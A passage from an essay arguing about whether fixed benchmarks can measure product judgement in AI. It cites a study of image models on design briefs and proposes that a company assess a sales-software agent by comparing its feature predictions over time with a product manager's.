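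The opposing view is that no fixed test will capture all of good judgement. One reason is that a fixed test rewards answers somebody already recognised as good, while part of a design's value lies in being different. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six image models on 403 briefs based on award-winning posters, packaging and other designs. One of the six scored higher overall than the award winners, but all six scored lower on originality. A single model did the judging and the work was images, so the result may not apply to software. But if every maker of sales software used agents trained on the same suite, they might all add the same Monday email, and none would win customers with it.

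Product decisions go out of date, just as refund policies and tax rules do. An export button that is worth building this year may be pointless next year if customers' own agents can read the figures directly.

These are good arguments against relying on a fixed test, but they don't show that AI can't acquire product sense. Companies have no fixed test for product managers either, and judge them largely by their record. The sales-software company could do the same with an agent. For each new request, the agent would decide whether to build the feature and predict how many customers would use it within three months. After 50 requests, the company could compare the agent's predictions with what happened and with predictions its product manager made at the same time. The requests would change with the market, so the test would stay current. To learn whether the agent was right to turn requests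 down, the company would also have to build a few of the rejected features, chosen at random.
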